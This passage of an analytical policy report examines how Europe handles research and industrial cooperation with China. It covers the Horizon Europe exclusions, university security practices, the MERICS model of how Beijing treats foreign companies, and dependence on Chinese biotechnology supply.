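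China has monitored foreign science systematically since the late 1950s. A state institute collects foreign patents, publications and research policies, and advises the government on them. According to Science|Business' *Europe needs to understand Chinese research* (2022), China had more than 140 science and technology diplomats in 52 countries. They find out what Chinese industry needs, look for it in foreign companies and laboratories, and list targets for investment or licensing.

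Arcesati and colleagues suggest that Europe build its own system for analysing public information about Chinese science, make more use of its science attachés in China and consider listing foreign technologies it would like to acquire. They also propose a register of failed collaborations, such as China's participation in the satellite navigation project Galileo, which may have helped China build BeiDou, its own system with military uses.

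Arcesati and colleagues are mainly concerned that Europeans enter negotiations without knowing what they want. European officials often ask for reciprocity, meaning that knowledge, access and funding should flow in both directions. But Arcesati and colleagues think unequal access is built into China's strategy, so Beijing has little interest in correcting it. They think Europe would do better to ask for specific things it needs.

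A list would help Europe choose which technologies to pursue, but it would not make China share them. Arcesati (2026) reports in *Shepherded by Brussels, Europe awakens to Chinese technology* that in July 2025 China began requiring companies to have a licence to export several battery technologies. In AI, Chinese companies already give away many of their models, so Europe may gain more from people who can test and adapt them.

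The EU and Germany have acted on the need for expertise, though mostly with small sums. In 2021 the EU offered €8 million for independent research on contemporary China, and Germany announced €5 million. The European Commission's *Widening participation and strengthening the European Research Area* lists a further EU call, on China's science and innovation system, for 2027. Beijing has made such work harder for MERICS by blacklisting its researchers in 2021 in retaliation for EU sanctions over the repression of Uyghurs.

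### Which parts of Horizon Europe are closed to China?

The Commission adopted the 2026–2027 work programme for Horizon Europe on 11 December 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission’s 2026-2027 work programme simplifies participation and funding procedures*. Junusova and Hmaidi date the exclusion of Chinese organisations to February 2026. The programme is worth more than €14 billion, and its rules on China depend on the type of project:

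- **Research and innovation actions** mainly produce new knowledge or test whether a technology is feasible. Organisations based in China can join only certain parts of the programme, as UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* explains. These cover some of the work on culture and society, on climate, energy and transport, and on food and the environment, along with a few smaller schemes. Other calls are open to them only if the call documents say so.
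- **Innovation actions** are closer to a finished product. The restrictions here also apply to organisations in Europe that Chinese owners control, where a call in a critical technology area says so.

The list of open areas excludes health, civil security, and digital, industrial and space technologies, so Chinese organisations cannot normally join Horizon research projects on AI or quantum technology. Corvinus University's *Key changes in the Horizon Europe 2026-2027 Work Programme* cites the transfer of intellectual property, technology leakage and wider geopolitical risks as the reasons.

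The rules affect more than direct EU funding. Wessling and Bartsch (2026) point out in *Fragmented Europe* that Chinese partners used to take part in Horizon projects with their own money. They can no longer do so in the closed areas.

The EU's exclusions thus cover more fields than Groenewegen-Lau asked for, since he called for exclusion only in quantum research. But the Horizon rules do not bind national programmes, which he also wanted to close to Chinese quantum partners. National research budgets across the EU came to €128 billion in 2024, roughly ten times Horizon Europe's average annual spending.

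The rules may affect AI papers less than they appear to. Most joint papers that disclose their funding name a Chinese source, and scientists can still write them outside Horizon. The restrictions also apply to organisations, not nationalities, so they do not exclude a Chinese citizen who works at a European university.

The Horizon rules and the advice of Junusova and Hmaidi also differ in approach. The EU closes whole fields to organisations from one country, which is easy to administer and hard to evade. But this stops harmless projects in those fields, such as joint work on cancer detection, unless the Commission makes an exception.

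### Who decides in Germany and the Netherlands?

Outside EU programmes, universities usually make the decision. Germany's constitution protects academic freedom, and its universities have mainly relied on non-binding guidelines. Some universities employ lawyers and other experts who advise on Chinese partners. Junusova and Hmaidi wrote in 2026 that Germany and other countries had "done little" to turn the EU's 2024 recommendation on research security into binding rules.

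Wessling and Bartsch describe a continuing argument in Germany. Security officials want more caution to prevent unwanted technology transfers, while scientists warn of the "risks of not engaging". Attempts to reduce risks often meet resistance because many scientists and companies see not working with China as a risk.

Arcesati and colleagues identify a basic weakness of self-regulation. A scientist gains a publication or a grant from a project immediately, while any damage to European security or industry comes later and falls on everyone. Better information does not remove that incentive, but it can change decisions. The 2023 AI study mentions two cases. iFLYTEK, a company that makes monitoring tools for the Chinese police, had approached a speech recognition researcher, and a mathematician working on target recognition was about to invite a Chinese scientist involved in killer drones.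 Both researchers took security advice, and neither collaboration went ahead.

The Dutch government is more active. It runs a national contact point where universities can ask for advice on knowledge security. Public concern had grown after Huawei paid €3.5 million for a university laboratory working on multilingual online search. In 2023 MERICS wrote that the Netherlands was about to introduce security checks on researchers in sensitive fields. Unlike the Horizon rules, such checks could cover a doctoral student from a Chinese defence university who joins a Dutch laboratory. When Junusova and Hmaidi described Dutch policy in 2026, they mentioned only the contact point. France has gone further, protecting certain research areas under its current system since 2011.

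These differences matter because a Chinese partner that one country turns away can try another. This has already happened with equipment, when refrigerators were sold from Finland after a British refusal, and nothing stops it from happening with research projects. Wessling and Bartsch count Hungary, Ireland, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain among the countries that put cooperation first.

### What are the objections to tighter limits?

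China regularly criticizes EU measures of this kind, even when they formally apply to all countries. The most serious objection for Europe is that it could cut itself off from leading research. The Australian think tank ASPI ranks China first in research on 66 of the 74 technologies it tracks. Joint AI papers are cited more often than purely European ones, though partly because papers with several authors generally are.

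Supporters of limits can reply that high-quality research may also have high military value. Junusova and Hmaidi note that China increasingly allocates research money according to strategic priorities, including military ones. This justifies refusing projects on surveillance or targeting, but not refusing all work with a strong Chinese AI group. British universities in particular would find their Chinese co-authors hard to replace.

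Another objection is that suspicion can fall on innocent people. Under its China Initiative, the US Justice Department prosecuted academics who had not declared their links to China. It won some convictions, including that of the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber in December 2021, but critics accused it of harassing Chinese-American scientists over harmless administrative errors. Arcesati and colleagues call this a warning against overreach. The 2023 study accordingly recommends keeping any checks on staff narrow enough to avoid discrimination by nationality. Checking a person's employer, funding and project comes closer to that standard than checking their passport, but it takes more time.

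The Next Web's *The EU’s strategic rebalancing of research partnerships with China* (2026) warns that exclusion might also encourage separate research systems with less and less knowledge of each other. The 2023 study adds that a break in AI cooperation would remove chances to work together on safety. Chinese officials attended the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, and Siemens was doing research on safe and responsible AI with Chinese partners. Safety research is a good candidate for an exception, since both sides benefit if the other's systems are reliable. Under the current Horizon rules, a Chinese institute could normally join such a project only if the Commission wrote that exception into the call.

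## What should Europe do about its companies' research and production in China?

The Horizon rules and university guidelines do not apply to a European company that opens a laboratory in Shanghai with its own money. Groenewegen-Lau studied such companies with Jacob Gunter, who leads MERICS's work on the Chinese economy. Gunter previously spent four years at the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, which represents European companies there. Their June 2025 report is the last of three. The first two drew on surveys and interviews of the Chamber's members. The third also drew on a two-day conference in Berlin in December 2024 with people from companies, industry associations, universities and think tanks.

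Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter argue that the interests of European companies in China and those of Europe have diverged. The companies first exported to China, then moved some production there, then most of their production and suppliers, and finally research. They argued that this was good for Europe because larger global sales would pay for more engineering and management jobs at home. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter accept that this argument was convincing for decades, while the companies' business in China still needed European parts and ideas.

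Many companies now try to protect their business in China from new sanctions or export bans through **localisation**, which means moving production, suppliers, data or research there so that the business can run on its own. Research suits this strategy well because a company that can no longer transfer new knowledge can still use what it has already moved, while one that can no longer import a component may have to stop production at once. But a self-sufficient Chinese branch needs less from Europe, and government officials kept asking Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter what good localisation would do European citizens.

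In the chip industry, European companies' interests have drifted less and still largely match Europe's. Many of these companies refuse to move their best technology to China because they fear losing their lead.

### How does Beijing decide which foreign companies to welcome?

Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter sort technologies by how strategic Beijing considers them and how far foreign companies are ahead of Chinese ones. This gives three classes of treatment, which they name after the parts of an aircraft:

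- **Business class** is for companies with strategic technology that Chinese rivals cannot yet match. Beijing may offer them full ownership of their Chinese subsidiary, land, subsidies, tax breaks and better support in patent disputes. Lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, are an example. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in them.
- **Economy class** is for companies whose technology matters less to Beijing's plans. European carmakers know more about combustion engines than their Chinese rivals, but Beijing has little strategic use for this knowledge. It offers these companies few favours and accepts them because they bring jobs and taxes.
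- **The cargo hold** is for companies with strategic technology in which Chinese firms have caught up. Foreign makers of telecoms equipment ended up here once China had its own 5G suppliers. Beijing leaves such companies to wither or pushes them out.

A company in business class that loses its lead moves straight to the cargo hold. It could move to economy class only if Beijing stopped caring about its technology, which rarely happens. The move can begin before the Chinese product is as good as the foreign one, because Beijing may steer orders towards a domestic product once it is good enough. The Chinese company then earns more money for research, while the foreign company has less to spend on staying ahead.

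*Lab leader, market ascender* (Brown and Groenewegen-Lau 2025), a report on Chinese biotechnology, gives another example from gene sequencing. In 2010 BGI, the genomics company from the Copenhagen case, used a loan from a Chinese state bank to buy 128 sequencing machines from the American market leader, Illumina. BGI later bought a different American company and began to make its own machines. Illumina's share of the Chinese market fell from 59 percent in 2020 to 26.5 percent in 2024, and in February 2025 China banned it from exporting its products there. However, China imposed the ban during a trade dispute with the United States, which may have been as much a reason for it as BGI's progress.

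The model is more useful for predicting how the Chinese government will treat a company than how well the company will perform. German carmakers' sales in China fell to a 13-year low in 2025, according to Wessling and Bartsch's *Germany* (2026), although most of the carmakers' technology is in economy class. They were losing customers to better electric cars, which can happen without any push from Beijing.

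Cars also don't fit the model well. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter treat most car technology as less strategic, yet they list electric vehicles, high-speed rail and 5G among the successes of Beijing's policy of shifting the market to domestic firms. They also expect batteries and connected cars to become more strategic, so a company in economy class may not be safe there for long.

The fall may have been faster in telecoms equipment than it would be in other industries, because China's telecoms operators are state-owned and the government can redirect their orders. It has much less control over what private drivers buy. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter note that the European companies losing ground in telecoms had moved more research and technology to China than chip companies have. This is a warning, but it does not prove that moving research caused the loss.

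The report's charts also don't measure how strategic a technology is. The categories for the chip industry came from brainstorming, so they reflect what informed people thought in late 2024.

### How much do the company surveys show?

The report's investment figures come from *Innovating in China. 2024 Strategic Landscape for Multinationals*, a survey by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. Of the companies surveyed, 61 percent were investing more in innovation in China than the year before and 24 percent were investing less. Local competition put 95 percent under high pressure on price, but only 11 percent felt high pressure on quality.

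The survey covered multinationals from Europe and elsewhere. A year later, Asia Growth Partners' *Innovating in China 2025* (2025) gave similar results, with seven in ten companies raising their innovation budgets and 14 percent cutting them, but only 49 companies took part in that edition. The two surveys are reasonable evidence that multinationals already in China are not abandoning research there, but they cannot show what European industry as a whole is doing.

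The evidence for localisation comes from the EU Chamber's own 2024 survey, in which 41 percent of companies reported some form of decoupling between their Chinese operations and headquarters over the previous two years. "Some form" could mean a separate computer system or a Chinese branch that needs nothing from Europe, and these would affect European jobs very differently. The Chamber also reported that separation had caused misunderstandings with headquarters, delayed projects and led some companies to reduce or close operations.

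None of these surveys measures what Europe loses. To do that, researchers would have to compare jobs, profits and research in Europe at companies that localised heavily with those at similar companies that did not. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter's claim that interests have diverged is plausible and fits what companies and officials told them, but it rests mainly on their own reasoning.

### What do they recommend?

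Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter want governments to do more for companies that keep strategic technology out of China. These companies give up sales and help protect Europe's economic security, but they may still lose to Chinese rivals with stronger state support. The report suggests considering export controls on specific technologies and industrial policy for strategic sectors, along with simpler regulation and lower energy costs. Common export controls would also prevent a less cautious European competitor from taking an order that another company refuses, as one did with the quantum refrigerators.

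They also want Europe to bring in Chinese technology where it helps. They think it is better for a Chinese company to make batteries in Europe and share some of its knowledge than for Europe just to import the batteries. But Chinese companies usually keep their core technology at home and do only the last steps of production abroad, in countries such as Hungary, Morocco and Turkey. Beijing restricts exports of some battery technology and has informally advised its carmakers not to invest in EU countries that voted for tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Europe can invite Chinese factories, but it has much less influence over what knowledge comes with them. More Chinese plants could also increase Europe's dependence on Chinese suppliers.

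They also urge governments to act quickly and accept "good enough" measures instead of waiting for perfect ones. The delays over refrigerator exports suggest that this is good advice for export controls. It is riskier for subsidies, because governments find them hard to withdraw once factories and jobs depend on them.

Many headquarters rely on local staff for their knowledge of China, and those staff may make decisions that suit the Chinese branch better than the whole company. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter suggest sending more junior and senior employees to China and promoting Chinese managers to headquarters. They asked companies that complained of losing their best Chinese staff to competitors how many of those staff had ever been promoted to headquarters.

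Staff rotation is probably their best-supported recommendation. In the 2025 survey by Asia Growth Partners, disagreement between headquarters and China teams was the most common obstacle to innovation, named by almost a quarter of companies. More than half now set their innovation priorities in China, up from 36 percent a year earlier. Rotation is cheap and needs no new law, although companies with strategic technology would have to monitor what knowledge their staff take with them.

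### Could a "grand bargain" work?

Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter end by cautiously suggesting that Europe should not completely write off a "grand bargain". Governments would reduce regulation in general and support strategic sectors. In exchange, companies would think of themselves less as multinationals and more as European companies when they deal with China.

Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter call choosing the strategic sectors difficult but essential, and leave it to policymakers. Their model sorts technologies by what Beijing wants, so it does not determine which sectors are strategic for Europe. Chip machines would probably be on Europe's list as well as Beijing's. Combustion engines matter little to Beijing, but many German jobs depend on them, so Berlin might want to protect an industry that other governments would rather let shrink.

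It is also unclear how governments would hold companies to their side of the deal. General deregulation benefits every company, including those that ignore European interests, and a government cannot easily withdraw it from just one of them. Subsidies are easier to tie to conditions. Under a 2022 US law, companies that take chip subsidies must agree not to substantially expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. The EU could do the same, but the condition would bind only companies that accept the subsidy, and a carmaker that earns a large part of its profits in China might turn it down.

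The bargain would be most likely to work in the chip industry, where companies already have their own reasons to hold back, and hardest to enforce in the car industry, where companies see research in China as their best chance of catching up.

### Why is he more open to cooperation in biotechnology?

In an April 2025 report, updated in February 2026, Groenewegen-Lau and his MERICS colleague Alexander Brown see more room for cooperation in biotechnology than in some other critical technologies, mainly because Chinese biotechnology companies still need the rest of the world. China overtook the US and the EU in influential biotechnology papers in 2016, but in 2024 it had less than 5 percent of the world market, compared with Europe's 31 percent.

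The Chinese government is partly responsible for this gap because it keeps medicines cheap. Between 2019 and 2024, companies had to cut the prices of new drugs by an average of 50 to 65 percent to get them onto the public insurance list. The makers of expensive new treatments therefore look for partners and customers abroad. The Chinese company Legend Biotech developed a cell therapy for bone marrow cancer with the American company Johnson & Johnson, which paid USD 350 million in 2017 and more later. Sales of the therapy reached USD 900 million in 2024.

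Brown and Groenewegen-Lau think it is broadly in Europe's interest for its companies to continue their research and production in China, since Chinese state support lowers the cost of discovering and testing drugs that Europeans can then use. They would keep Europe open to Chinese talent, companies and investment. But they also want it to screen investments, secure its supply of critical medicines, reconsider how it shares health data, which China treats as a national resource, and make it easier for its own biotechnology companies to raise money.

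Europe's most obvious weakness is its dependence on Chinese supply. In 2021 China provided about 79 percent, by volume, of the EU's imports of active ingredients for antibiotics. The figure excludes what Europe makes itself, but replacing such a large supplier would take time. Academic cooperation had already become harder. In mid-2024 the universities of Copenhagen and Aarhus ended their work with BGI after Danish intelligence warned of possible military and surveillance uses.

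### What did he tell the US Congress's China commission?

Groenewegen-Lau gave a darker account at a hearing in Washington on 5 June 2025. The agenda, USCC's *Dominance by Design* (2025), placed him on a panel about how China could use supply chains for coercion. His written testimony, *How China's Biotech Is Changing Global Ecosystems* (2025), describes a dependence on China that goes well beyond cheap ingredients. In 2024, 28 percent of the innovative drugs that large drug companies licensed came from China. Licensing deals from China to the West were worth a record USD 41.5 billion that year, 66 percent more than in 2023. He warned that Western companies could gradually lose the skills to test and manufacture complex drugs themselves.

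One of his figures is unreliable. He told the commission that 79 percent of American companies had at least one project whose cell banks or plasmids, the starting materials for many biological drugs, were stored in China, and that they would need two to eight years to build replacement capacity elsewhere. But the news report he cites and his own report with Brown both describe a survey in which 79 percent of companies had contracts with Chinese manufacturers, which is a much weaker form of dependence.

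He also argued that China's export control and biosecurity laws give Beijing legal cover to stop exporting medicines. The wording he quotes covers dual-use pathogens, toxins and related equipment, so applying it to ordinary antibiotics is a stretch. But the danger remains even if the wording doesn't cover them. *Chained to China* (2025), a chapter of the USCC's annual report, points out that China restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets between 2023 and 2025.

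His advice was to reduce this dependence without cutting scientific ties:

- **Production.** The US could offer tax credits for factories that make biological drugs and guarantee a minimum capacity for antibiotics at risk. It could also build up stocks of ingredients for which China supplies more than half of imports.
- **Information.** The US drug regulator could publish a list of risky dependencies twice a year, and officials could rehearse a complete stop in Chinese ingredient exports. Drug makers might also have to map the supply chain of every licensed drug.
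- **Partners and talent.** The US could guarantee loans for new contract manufacturers together with the EU, Canada and Australia, and offer preferential visas to foreign scientists.

Groenewegen-Lau also warned against a sudden break with China. He cited a 2022 estimate that replacing Chinese production capacity would cost USD 18 billion upfront and another USD 12 billion a year in labour. Drug companies would then probably test fewer new ideas. But he also suggested barring companies from US government contracts if they are subject to China's rules on human genetic material. This fits badly with his warning because it could exclude Western drug companies that run trials in China.

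The health policy expert Thomas Bollyky shares his main concern. In July 2026 Bollyky told a committee of the US House of Representatives that American dependence on China had spread from generic drugs to the development of new ones (*Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, 2026).

### Why do German companies see it differently?

More than half of the respondents to a survey by the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation, called scientific cooperation with China important or even essential for their work. According to Wessling and Bartsch, many German companies share the scientists' view that staying away from China is the greater risk. Companies increasingly ask politicians to leave them alone.

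German companies' commitment to China has grown since Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter's report. In late 2025, 56 percent of the 627 members surveyed by the German Chamber of Commerce in China planned to deepen their ties with Chinese partners, up from 40 percent in 2021, according to the South China Morning Post. In the Chamber's next survey, published on 7 December 2026, about 60 percent planned to increase their investment in China over the next two years, up from 53 percent. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also reports in *Around 60 pct of German firms plan to increase investment in China* (2026) that half of those surveyed regard China as a base for supplying customers worldwide.

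This partly answers the worry about self-sufficient Chinese branches. A company that develops a product in China and sells it worldwide can bring useful knowledge home. In the 2025 survey, 40 percent of companies reported such transfers to Germany, but 63 percent reported transfers from Germany to China. Using China as an export base could also replace production in Germany, which may benefit the company but harm its German workers.

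The views of the Chamber's members are a poor guide to whether Europe benefits. Companies that have left China are unlikely to take part, and those that remain have good reason to defend their investment. Even so, according to Xinhua, only about half of them thought technical knowledge gained in China could help the EU's competitiveness.

In a September 2026 survey by Germany's national chamber organisation, DIHK (2026), two-thirds of German companies called for the EU to present a united front. Only about a third were responding to Chinese competition by cooperating with Chinese partners, while three in five were concentrating on new products. The survey suggests some support for the government's half of a grand bargain, but not necessarily for limits on the companies' own decisions.

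The German government has adopted parts of the approach without asking companies for much in return. Chancellor Friedrich Merz's high-tech agenda, launched in October 2025, promises more chip production and competitive German battery production by 2035. The government also agreed on a research security framework at the end of 2025. On a visit to Beijing in February 2026, Merz asked for Chinese investment that creates jobs in Germany.

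Many Germans see the Chinese company CATL's battery factory in Arnstadt, Thuringia, as a model for this. It can make batteries for at least 200,000 electric cars a year, and German companies and universities can work with CATL without moving their own research to China. Wessling and Bartsch caution that it is unclear how the government will make sure that local companies and researchers benefit.
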